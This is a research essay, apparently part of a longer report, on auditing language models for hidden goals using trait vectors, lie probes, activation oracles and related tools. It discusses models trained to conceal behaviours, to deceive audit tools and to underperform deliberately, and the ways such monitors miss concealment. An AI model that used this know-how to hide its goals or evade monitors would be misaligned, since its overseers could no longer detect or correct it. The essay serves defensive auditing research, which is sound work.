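### Prompted and trained concealment compared

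The best evidence that training can weaken an internal signal comes from the comparison mentioned earlier. Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the same secret that their gender models had learned in training. The prompted model hides a belief because it is instructed to, while the fine-tuned models hide it without any instruction.

The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% on the prompted model, but its median across the 13 trained models was only 65%. The prompted and trained models all deny something they apparently know, and all write the hidden belief in their reasoning. If hiding a belief were enough to weaken the signal, the probe should have done badly on the prompted model too. Cooney and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to fine-tuning, not to the kind of behaviour. Still, the probe was less accurate on the prompted secret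 than on the same model's ordinary prompted lies, where it had reached 93%.

Comparing 85% with 65% exaggerates the effect, because the 85% covers only gender and the 65% covers all seven hidden behaviours. On the trained gender models alone, the AUC was about 83%, compared with 90% to 93% on the prompted model. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the separation between lies and honest answers fell from about 1.8–2.1 standard deviations to about 1.35, so roughly 65% to 75% of the signal remained. That loss would make a trait monitor less sensitive, but it wouldn't turn a large projection shift into a null result.

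Something other than suppression could also explain the drop. The probe learned from conversations in which a system prompt told the model to lie about which country a city is in. The prompted gender model's context also contained an instruction to deny something, while the trained models' contexts did not. The probe may have responded partly to the model's representation of that instruction. In that case, the probe did unusually well on the prompted model because it had an extra cue, and fine-tuning removed that cue without suppressing any sign of the lie.

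*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text, can weaken a probe at the answer position even when the model has no secret to protect. It studied how post-training affects probes that read a text's authorship. The probes changed little at the tokens of the text itself, but at the final position, where the answer forms, authorship became harder to decode in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. This happened even though each probe was trained and tested on the same version of its model. The same effect could weaken the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads only the "yes" or "no", and might have less effect on a trait monitor that averages over the whole response.

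Some of the trained denials may also be automatic, which would leave a lie probe with nothing to detect. The prompted comparison used only one base model and one secret, so it can't show whether the pattern holds more widely.

Even if fine-tuning weakened the signal, the comparison can't show that *concealment* training was responsible. Cooney and colleagues taught the hidden behaviour and the denial together, from the same transcripts. A model trained to assume the user's gender but never to deny it might have shown the same drop. AuditBench is better suited to this question because it trains the behaviour and the denial in separate stages, but its published comparisons cover how often an investigator succeeds rather than the strength of the signal.

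There is little evidence that concealment training suppresses a trait signal. Fine-tuning can probably make some internal signals harder to read, at least for some detectors. But the explanation requires that installing a goal raises a trait projection and that concealment training then lowers it, and nobody seems to have shown this. Until someone does, suppression is better treated as a possible partial cause of a null result than as the default explanation.

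### Models that act on their own activations

Suppression in the sense above does not require the model to intend it, because training can weaken a signal just by changing the weights. The claim that a model deliberately keeps its activations unremarkable assumes much more, namely that the model knows someone may read them, has a reason to avoid detection and can affect the relevant reading.

Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) reported activation-level deception of audit tools in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*. They tested only two hidden-behaviour models and no trait vectors, and the models did not devise the deception unaided. This is reasonable evidence that such deception is possible, but it doesn't show that models with hidden goals deceive audit tools on their own initiative.

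This claim is also the least likely of the three for the model organisms that researchers use today. AuditBench's concealment training rewarded models for what they wrote, so a model could do well just by learning to deny its behaviour. The training of Anthropic's score-seeking model also acted on text, by penalizing the model for mentioning flaws in reward models. Neither kind of training rewarded a model for controlling its projection onto a trait vector.

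A more capable model might have learned about trait monitors from published research, and its goal might give it a reason to evade them. Daniels and colleagues think current audit methods would not withstand a sufficiently capable misaligned model. An auditor of such a model can't dismiss deliberate concealment just because today's model organisms show no sign of it.

The auditor should not infer deliberate concealment from a normal reading, since a model with no hidden goal would produce the same reading. A useful comparison would be to run the suspect model on the same tasks, where its hidden goal is active, with and without telling it that someone is monitoring its activations. The auditor would also need to run this comparison on a model without the hidden goal as a control, because any mention of monitoring changes the text and could shift the projections by itself. If only the suspect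 model's readings moved towards normal, and it pursued its goal as before, there would be some reason to suspect deliberate concealment.

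## Experiments that separate the three explanations

All three explanations predict normal readings from the auditor's original trait vectors, so repeating that measurement can't distinguish them. The table lists five experiments for which the explanations predict different results, roughly in order of increasing effort. The experiments assume that the monitor has passed its positive controls and that the model holds its goal in the contexts the auditor measures. The predictions are inferences from the explanations, not experimental findings.

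| Experiment | Learned policy or knowledge | Direction mismatch | Suppression by concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the trait vectors again in the audited model | Readings stay normal | At least one reading rises | Readings stay mostly normal |
| Compare checkpoints before and after concealment training, using the original vectors | Normal at both | Normal at both | Raised before, normal after |
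| Train a probe for the goal itself | Works where the goal is active, may fail elsewhere | Works, probably in ordinary conversations too | Works better before concealment training than after |
| Inspect the whole activation difference | Mostly reflects the goal's subject | Includes a general change that the original vectors miss | Concealment training reverses part of the change that installing the goal caused |
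| Steer with the re-extracted direction, or remove it | Little effect on the goal behaviour | Removal weakens the goal behaviour | Removal has more effect before concealment training than after |

The first two experiments work well together because re-extraction can reveal a mismatch and the checkpoint comparison can reveal suppression. Alone, re-extraction provides little evidence about suppression, and the checkpoint comparison can't distinguish a mismatch from a learned policy.

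### Extracting the trait vectors again

The auditor repeats the standard extraction on the audited model, using questions from contexts where the concealed goal is active. For the model that puts chocolate in sushi, these would include requests for recipes. The auditor then projects the model's ordinary answers onto the new vector.

Goal-active answers differ from other answers in subject as well as in motive, so the comparison needs a reference model that processes the same text. Let $A$ be a set of the audited model's responses that the goal affected, and $N$ a set of similar responses that it didn't affect. With $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ for the mean projections in the audited and reference models, the useful quantity is

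$$D = \big[p_\theta(A) - p_\theta(N)\big] - \big[p_0(A) - p_0(N)\big].$$

If both models represent chocolate in the same way, its contribution to $D$ cancels. A shift that is equal in every context cancels too, so $D$ would miss a general change of character. The auditor should therefore also report the ordinary projection shift along the new vector.

An auditor can also build the vector from the model's own behaviour, much as Drake and Eberstadt did, by taking the mean activation of responses affected by the goal and subtracting the mean activation of unaffected responses. This avoids role-play and doesn't require the auditor to name the trait, but the vector may represent the goal's topic.

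Suppose such a vector has a component of 1 along a trait and 3 along the topic of chocolate. A response that moves 2 units along the topic and 0 along the trait has a projection of $(1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 2)/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.9$. The auditor would see a clear signal and might conclude that the original vectors had missed a trait.

Using many subjects reduces this problem. If the topic components for $n$ subjects are perpendicular and each has length 3, their average has length $3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 for nine subjects. The score-seeking model is well suited to this because the flaws it exploits range from programming style to health advice. To rule out chocolate as the explanation, the auditor can build the vector without any recipes, then test whether it separates recipes that exploit a flaw from recipes that don't.

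The vector might still represent knowledge about graders, which is relevant to every flaw. The auditor can check this by having the model read stories about people who pander to a boss or a teacher, with no mention of AI. A direction for a general eagerness to please should activate on these stories, whereas one for facts about reward models probably shouldn't. If the goal has a single subject, such as promoting one cloud provider, the auditor can't test transfer across subjects and must rely more on checks like this.

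### Comparing checkpoints around concealment training

The three-version comparison from the previous section (the original model, and the model before and after concealment training) is easy to run on the models in *AuditBench*. *AuditBench* trained the hidden behaviour into one LoRA adapter, froze it, trained a second adapter for concealment, and summed the two. Anyone with both adapters can leave out the second to recover the model as it was before concealment training.

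The same researcher can add only the concealment adapter to the original model, as a control for the general effects of concealment training. Suppose the mean projections are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Without concealment adapter | With concealment adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Without goal adapter | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| With goal adapter | 12.0 | 10.1 |

Concealment training lowers the projection by 1.9 in the model with the goal and by 1.0 in the model without it, so only 0.9 of the apparent suppression is specific to the goal. The model without the goal is an imperfect control because the concealment adapter was trained alongside the other adapter and may behave oddly without it.

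Concealment training may also change how strongly the model pursues its goal, especially if the training data include demonstrations of the behaviour, as in *AuditBench*. A fall in the projection might then only mean that the behaviour has weakened. The auditor should compare responses from the two checkpoints that show the behaviour about equally strongly.

Normal readings from the original vectors at both checkpoints would be good evidence against suppression along those vectors. But a signal along another direction could still have risen when the goal was installed and fallen afterwards. The auditor can test for this by re-extracting the vectors at the earlier checkpoint and using them at both checkpoints.

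This experiment may be impossible to run on a model that developed a goal on its own. Such a model might learn to hide the goal during the same reinforcement learning that produced it, in which case no checkpoint would have the goal without the concealment.

### Training a probe for the goal

An auditor who knows the goal, or has a good guess, can train a classifier to detect it from the model's activations, using responses labeled by whether the goal affected them. A linear probe can use any direction at its layer, so with enough data it should do about as well as the best possible trait vector at that layer and those tokens. A more elaborate probe might find information in the activations that the linear probe misses.

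The gap between the probe and the trait vector measures how much the trait vector misses. If the probe has an AUC of 0.95 and the trait vector 0.55, and scores are normally distributed with equal spread, their separations are about 2.3 and 0.18 standard deviations. The trait vector then captures about 8% of the separation available to a linear detector. This result would count against the explanation that concealment causes a broad loss of information, but either of the other two explanations could account for it.

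A probe can also succeed by detecting a particular fine-tuned model instead of its goal. To prevent this, the auditor needs several models with the goal and several without it, and has to test the probe on models not used to train it. This is feasible for researchers who build model organisms, but usually not for an auditor with one suspect model.

A goal probe should be trained and tested in contexts where the goal is active, because otherwise a failure to detect the goal is ambiguous. The lie probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on the mathematics model, for example, improved greatly once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Applying the goal probe to ordinary conversations afterwards gives some evidence about whether the goal is general or conditional.

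The probe can also make the checkpoint comparison more informative. The auditor trains one probe on the model before concealment training and applies it unchanged to the model afterwards, then trains a new probe on the later model. If the old probe fails but the new one works, concealment training has moved the signal without removing it.

### Activation oracles

An auditor who has no labelled examples of the goal can try an activation oracle, a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about a model's system prompt and predicting the words before or after a set of activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

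The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. To insert an activation $v$, the researchers give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder token and change the placeholder's own activation $h$, near the start of the network, to

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This rescales every inserted vector to the same length relative to $h$, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its size. If the auditor inserts the difference between two models' activations, a negligible difference looks as big as a large one, and the auditor has to measure the size separately.

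Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. This generalisation is impressive because the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, but an auditor would still get a wrong answer about four times out of five.

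Success also varies a lot between experiments. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the secret word 94% of the time from models trained only on the guessing game. Karvonen and colleagues used models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat. This may explain some of the difference, but the base models and prompts differed too.

In the same experiment, training the oracle on the audited model made it much worse at recovering the secret word. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word recovered the right one 71% of the time, compared with 35% for those trained on a model with the same word. The word was still decodable inside the oracle, which had apparently learned not to output it. An auditor should therefore use an oracle trained on the model from before the suspect fine-tuning.

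In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found further problems on more realistic tasks. About half of the oracle's answers were generic, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were invented. For example, on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

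Correct answers can also be misleading, because the oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. To test for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model logic problems with or without a necessary piece of information, then made it write the same words in both cases. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 pairs, so it had apparently relied on the words rather than the model's confusion. An auditor would make a similar mistake by treating the answer "the model is thinking about chocolate" as a discovery about the model's goal, when the oracle may only have recovered nearby text about chocolate.

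For sycophancy, the oracle in Jakkli and colleagues' study had an AUC of at most 0.60, while a probe on the same activations had 0.77, although the probe was tested on its own training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute such near-chance results largely to calibration. Their version of the original oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy on a sycophancy task was 0.50, but its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC, so this explanation applies to their result only if they computed it from the oracle's final answers instead of its probabilities.

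Agreement between repeated answers is a useful check. Bauer and colleagues asked their oracle for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five methods in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* and found that it is better to have the oracle score each candidate goal if the auditor can list them in advance. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. None of these methods corrects an error that the oracle makes consistently, so its answers are better treated as leads to test than as evidence for one of the three explanations.

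### Inspecting the whole activation difference

A trait vector measures movement along one direction that the auditor chose in advance. The auditor can instead start from the whole difference between the two models' activations and try to work out what it represents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this approach can be surprisingly informative, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

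They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text and used only the first five tokens of each. At a middle layer, they computed the average difference at each token position:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x \big[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big].$$

They then interpreted $\bar\delta_j$ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token and looked at which words the model predicted. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding a large multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations while it wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments". When they steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

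To test how useful this was, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each of 33 models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, and the others included models with emergent misalignment and models that hid a secret word.

| Agent's evidence | Identified the general subject | Identified it in detail |
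|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, with 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences remained informative even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before any chat training. They tried this on only five sets of false facts in two models, but the result suggests that an auditor may not need the exact checkpoint from before the suspect training.

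These results complicate the distinction between a policy and a trait. A change of character should appear mostly in $b$ from the first explanation, which corresponds to the average difference on unrelated text. But a model that has learned false facts about baking cakes also has a readable change in $b$, and that is not a character trait. So a general difference is not enough to support a mismatch. The auditor also has to check that the difference represents a disposition and not just a topic.

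The method may be better at identifying the topic of a model's training than at detecting that something is wrong with the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle activation differences from six models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Its descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, a score for identifying the training topic but not recognizing that something was wrong with the model. However, ordinary chat made up half the training data and most of these models weren't broadly misaligned, so there may have been nothing more to find.

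Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to read. They think the constant difference is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always representing cakes a little. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On unrelated text it fell in two of them, as we would expect if the difference came from overfitting.

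Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents reduced the signal considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small Llama model, the one-to-ten mix was enough to remove the signal, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which is much broader, left little or no readable trace.

*AuditBench* offers a rough comparison, because half the training conversations for its conversation-trained models were ordinary. Tools that use activations gave its investigator little help on those models, but raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker form of concealment training. This fits the warning, although the two groups of models differ in other ways.

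A readable difference in a model organism is therefore weak evidence about whether an auditor could read a goal that emerged during broad training. The same caution applies to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which was also tested on narrowly fine-tuned models. It trains a sparse dictionary on both models together and reserves part of it for features that they don't share. It found features relevant to the behaviour in all 10 models tested, compared with 6 for the next-best method of this kind, and the researchers confirmed each finding by steering.

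Computing the difference separately for each stage of training helps distinguish the three explanations. If concealment training suppressed a trait signal, the difference from that stage should point partly opposite to the difference from installing the goal. The auditor should also repeat the calculation on prompts where the goal is active, since a conditional policy may barely affect the average over unrelated text.

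### Steering with the direction or removing it

The previous experiments show what the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. Suppose re-extraction has produced a direction $v$ that responds when the goal is active. The auditor can remove it from every activation while the model writes,

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,$$

and measure whether the goal behaviour becomes less common. Steering with $v$ should instead make the behaviour more common. If both work and the direction transfers across subjects, the case for a mismatch is much better.

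Removing any direction that the model uses may damage it, so the auditor needs a stronger control than a random vector. Minder and colleagues used the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. This is probably a direction the model uses, but not one specifically related to the fine-tuning. The auditor should also measure coherence and ordinary performance, because a model might stop adding chocolate to recipes only because it can no longer write them.

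If removing the direction doesn't stop the behaviour, the direction wasn't necessary for it. This favours a learned policy, but not conclusively, because the model may represent the trait along several directions or restore it at a later layer. Interventions during training are even harder to interpret. For example, misalignment increased when Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its persona.

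Drake and Eberstadt also describe a way to test a direction that a model represents but doesn't express. They took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8% of the recipient's responses were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. An auditor who suspects suppression could take a direction from the concealed model and add it to the version from before concealment training. An effect would show that the direction can still cause the behaviour, but not that concealment training had suppressed it.

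Even a large effect may not reveal why the model behaves as it does. For example, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which used prompts instead of steering, gave models the objective of maximising quarterly returns, then varied whether concealing information would preserve or forfeit the gains. A model pursuing the objective should conceal more when concealment preserves the gains.

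In one version of the test, the objective increased concealment in Gemma by 12 percentage points when concealment was profitable and by 3 points when it was costly. In Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The objective increased concealment in all eight comparisons, although a model pursuing it should conceal less when concealment is costly. The increase was smaller in the costly case, which might mean that the models took some account of the payoff. The analysis was exploratory, and checks of whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below the researchers' standard. Still, if the experiment had tested only the profitable case, the models would have seemed to be concealing information for profit.

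Auditors can use the same design with steering. They could steer the score-seeking model along the direction thought to represent eagerness to please graders, once with an article saying that graders like chocolate and once with an article saying that they dislike it. If the direction represents that motive, steering should increase the chocolate in the first case and reduce it in the second. If steering adds chocolate in both cases, the direction probably represents chocolate or a habit of adding it.

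Confessions are a particularly poor measure of success because honesty steering produced false ones in *AuditBench*. The auditor should measure whether steering changes the goal behaviour itself, and check any confession against other evidence.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an auditor starts with equal odds on the three explanations and runs the two experiments that take the least effort. The original vectors give normal readings before and after concealment training, but the re-extracted vectors give a signal. The likelihoods in this table are invented. Each is the probability of the result if that explanation is true.

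| | Learned policy or knowledge | Direction mismatch | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood of normal readings at both checkpoints | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the checkpoint comparison | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Likelihood of a signal from the re-extracted vectors | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both experiments | 12% | 85% | 3% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two likelihoods in each column, which gives 0.08, 0.56 and 0.02, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.66. The order of the experiments doesn't affect the result. The checkpoint comparison nearly eliminates suppression but doesn't separate the other two explanations. Re-extraction then strongly favours a mismatch.

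If the re-extracted vectors give no signal, the likelihoods are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the final probabilities are 69%, 23% and 8%. This result is weaker evidence than the positive result, because a mismatch may persist if the auditor re-extracts the wrong traits.

The conclusion depends heavily on how well the auditor has controlled for the goal's topic. The likelihood of 0.1 for a learned policy assumes that the new vectors would rarely respond to such a policy. If the vectors strongly encode the topic of chocolate, that likelihood might be 0.5, and the probabilities become 41% for a policy, 57% for a mismatch and 2% for suppression. A mismatch is then only slightly more likely than not, although the result had seemed fairly decisive. Auditors should therefore estimate this likelihood by repeating the extraction on a model that they have given a narrow policy with no associated trait.

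Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two results are independent given the explanation. They may not be, since both experiments use the same model and often the same prompts. A poor choice of prompts could distort both results.

The table also treats the explanations as exclusive, although a model could have both a mismatch and some suppression. In that case, the original vectors would give normal readings at both checkpoints whether or not concealment training had weakened the signal elsewhere. If we add this combination as a fourth possibility with the same starting odds, and give it likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4, its probability ends up at 33% and that of a mismatch alone falls to 57%. An auditor who considered only the three exclusive explanations would therefore dismiss suppression too early.

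When several explanations may hold, it can be more useful to ask how much of the behaviour depends on each than to ask which one is correct. Suppose the original model exploits grader flaws in 20% of opportunities and the audited model in 40%. If removing the re-extracted direction reduces the rate to 30%, without affecting ordinary performance, half of the increase depends on that direction. A learned policy may be responsible for the rest. The shares for different mechanisms needn't add up to 100%, however, because either mechanism alone might be enough to produce the same behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a particular recipe.

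## What the null result allows an auditor to claim

The experiments will rarely narrow the explanations down to one, but even rough probabilities for each are useful because the explanations have different consequences for persona-based audits.

### What each explanation implies

If the concealed goal is a learned policy or a piece of knowledge, better trait vectors won't help detect it. The monitor may be measuring the model's character correctly, and the character may be fine. Trait monitors then cover only the risks that come from bad character, and the auditor has to look for other risks in the model's behaviour and training data.

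In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a similar difficulty with openly bad behaviour. The researchers cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action, then had both the final model and a version from before post-training continue them. Post-training had made cheating on tasks and overeager actions more common. They struggled to trace these changes to particular internal representations, but in some cases a simple text search found training data that rewarded closely related behaviour. An auditor who suspects a learned policy should probably search the training data this way before extracting more trait vectors.

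If the directions are mismatched, the auditor can repair the monitor by widening the list of traits and re-extracting the vectors from the audited model. The null result then applies only to the original monitor. But an auditor who makes this repair after learning the goal has an unfair advantage. An auditor who knows about the chocolate will re-extract vectors using recipes, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no reason to choose. The repaired monitor therefore needs testing on models whose goals played no part in the repair.

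If concealment suppresses the signal, the models that conceal best will also look the most normal, so a normal reading is least informative about the models that matter most. Testing more traits may not help. There is little evidence so far that concealment suppresses the signal, but an auditor usually can't rule it out without a checkpoint from before concealment training.

### A model whose goals are unknown

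So far the auditor has known that the goal exists. In a real audit, the question is how much a normal reading should reduce the probability of a hidden goal. Let $\pi$ be the probability before the test, $s$ the monitor's sensitivity, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it flags a model without a hidden goal. If the monitor raises no alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

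Suppose $\pi$ is 10% and $f$ is 5%. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 don't. A monitor with 30% sensitivity misses 70 of the 100 and correctly passes 855 of the 900. Of the 925 models that pass, 70 have a hidden goal, or 7.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Probability of a hidden goal after no alarm | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
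| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |

A monitor with 30% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate is worth having, because an alarm raises the probability of a concealed goal from 10% to 40%. But the absence of an alarm lowers that probability only to 7.6%, and cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would lower it only slightly further, to 7.3%. If the auditor reduces false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, sensitivity will usually fall too, and a normal reading may become less informative.

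An average sensitivity can also hide a monitor's failure to detect well-concealed goals. Suppose half the models with hidden goals conceal them badly and half conceal them well, and the monitor flags 55% of the first group and 5% of the second. Its average sensitivity is 30%, so a null result still lowers the overall probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 7.6%. That reduction comes entirely from badly concealed goals, whose probability falls from 5% to 2.4%, while the probability of a well-concealed goal rises slightly, from 5% to 5.1%.

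### Sensitivity measured on deliberately built models

An auditor can't measure sensitivity on the suspect model, because that would require knowing whether it has a hidden goal. The estimate has to come from model organisms, and there are usually few of them. If a monitor flagged all 13 models in a test set, the 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity would be $0.05^{1/13}$, or about 79%. Supporting a claim of 90% would take 29 detections out of 29. Both calculations treat the models as independent, which they aren't if they share a base model and a training method.

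Testing more models wouldn't solve the problem if real hidden goals differ from the ones in the test models. Cooney and colleagues think their model organisms, which were trained on a prompted model's transcripts, probably still resemble prompted models, whereas real lying could emerge at any stage of training and look different internally. This is a particular concern for trait vectors because they also come from prompted behaviour. If they share that origin with the test models but not with a real hidden goal, the measured sensitivity would be too high.

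No one trained these model organisms to evade detectors either. If a developer trains a model against a monitor, even accidentally, the monitor's measured sensitivity might not hold for that model.

The error could also go the other way. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four worked better on more capable models (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). But those models were prompted to lie, so the trend may not apply to concealment learned in training.

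Ordinary mistakes that inflate a probe's measured sensitivity also matter, and they distort a null result much more than an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. If we treated these figures as sensitivities for hidden goals, with a 10% prior, the probability of a hidden goal after no alarm would be about 0.4% with the first and 2.9% with the second. The probability after an alarm would be nearly the same in both cases.

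### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors, and the distinction also applies to trait monitors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of many auditing tools, and it can be useful even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest. Their example is being at least 95% confident that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

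Researchers can test the weak hope by building models that pursue a bad goal and checking whether the detector helps catch them. To test the strong hope, they also have to show that the models hold the beliefs they deny, which brings back the circularity of belief verification.

An auditor's 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal can come mostly from the prior. An auditor who starts with a 10% probability of a hidden goal is already 90% confident that there isn't one. If the monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate, a sensitivity of 55% is enough for a null result to raise that confidence to 95%. An auditor who starts at 50% would need a sensitivity of 95%. A safety claim should therefore state the prior, so that readers can tell how much of the confidence came from the monitor.

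Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach for current lie detectors, while the weak hope is more plausible. Later probes from Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest this is somewhat too pessimistic for some models. On the enterprise tier of their Bird Labs model, the probe had 94% sensitivity at a 2% false-alarm rate, so a null result would reduce a 10% prior probability of a concealed goal to 0.7%. But the median sensitivity across their eight models was 40%, which would reduce it only to 6.4%, and auditors don't know in advance which kind of model they are auditing. These figures are for a single denial of a named goal, so the auditor also has to think of the right goal to ask about. Asking more questions would help if the probe's errors were independent, but not if it consistently fails on a particular model.

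Trait monitors are further from fulfilling the strong hope than lie probes are, because most trait vectors don't measure beliefs and their sensitivity to concealed goals is unknown. The weak hope is more reasonable, especially for goals that change a model's general character. A tool that doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge also has some value. Cooney and colleagues think even an honest model could probably have a misaligned goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

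Under the weak hope, it matters how much the tools' failures overlap. If two monitors with 30% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate both find nothing, and their errors are independent, a 10% prior probability of a concealed goal falls to 5.7%. If the second monitor always gives the same result as the first, the probability falls only to 7.6%. Two sets of trait vectors from the same prompts are probably closer to the second case, so an auditor should add a tool that works differently.

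### Preference probes

One such tool measures a model's preferences rather than its character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the model repeatedly received two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and chose which to complete, and the researchers used these choices to score each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation at the end of the task prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

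The probe seems to follow the model's preferences as well as the topic. It scored harmful responses 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same subjects with the default Assistant, but 1.15 points higher with an evil persona. A comparison probe that used only a separate model's representation of the text still scored them 1.01 points lower.

The probe's sensitivity to particular subjects could be more useful for auditing. When the researchers told a model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, the changes in the probe's scores on related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. An auditor might hope to detect a trained preference for one cloud provider in the same way. But the cheese preference was stated in the prompt, and the experiments included no model with a hidden objective.

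It is also unclear how far a preference probe transfers between personas. The abstract in the ICML programme describes the representation as "largely shared across personas", but a revised version claims only that some preference information transfers. The revised wording fits the results better. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, and the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. The probe is clearly better than assuming that the two personas have the same preferences, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

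The preference probe transferred between personas trained into a small Llama model, but hardly at all between the default Qwen Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. The Qwen result is discouraging because hidden objectives also come from training. An auditor should therefore train a new probe on the suspect model and compare that model's preferences with the reference model's. If the suspect model chooses tasks strategically to hide its goal, though, the new probe will learn from misleading choices.

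### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to report their own behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when questioned. A second training stage taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

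The auditor attaches the finished adapter to a suspect model and asks what is unusual about it. On *AuditBench*, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

An auditor can't use the 59% as the sensitivity in the calculation above, because every *AuditBench* model has a hidden behaviour and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. False alarms are a serious problem for this method. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often describes behaviours from its own training that the model doesn't have, especially when they attach it to the original Llama. When they tested it on two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of its responses described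 deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that don't underperform. Such a response is therefore only about twice as likely from a model that deliberately underperforms.

The adapter also had mixed success with an open replica of Anthropic's score-seeking model. Over 100 questions, the replica reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported trying to please a reward model. The auditor would have had a useful list of behaviours but would still have had to infer the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, which may partly explain the mixed results.

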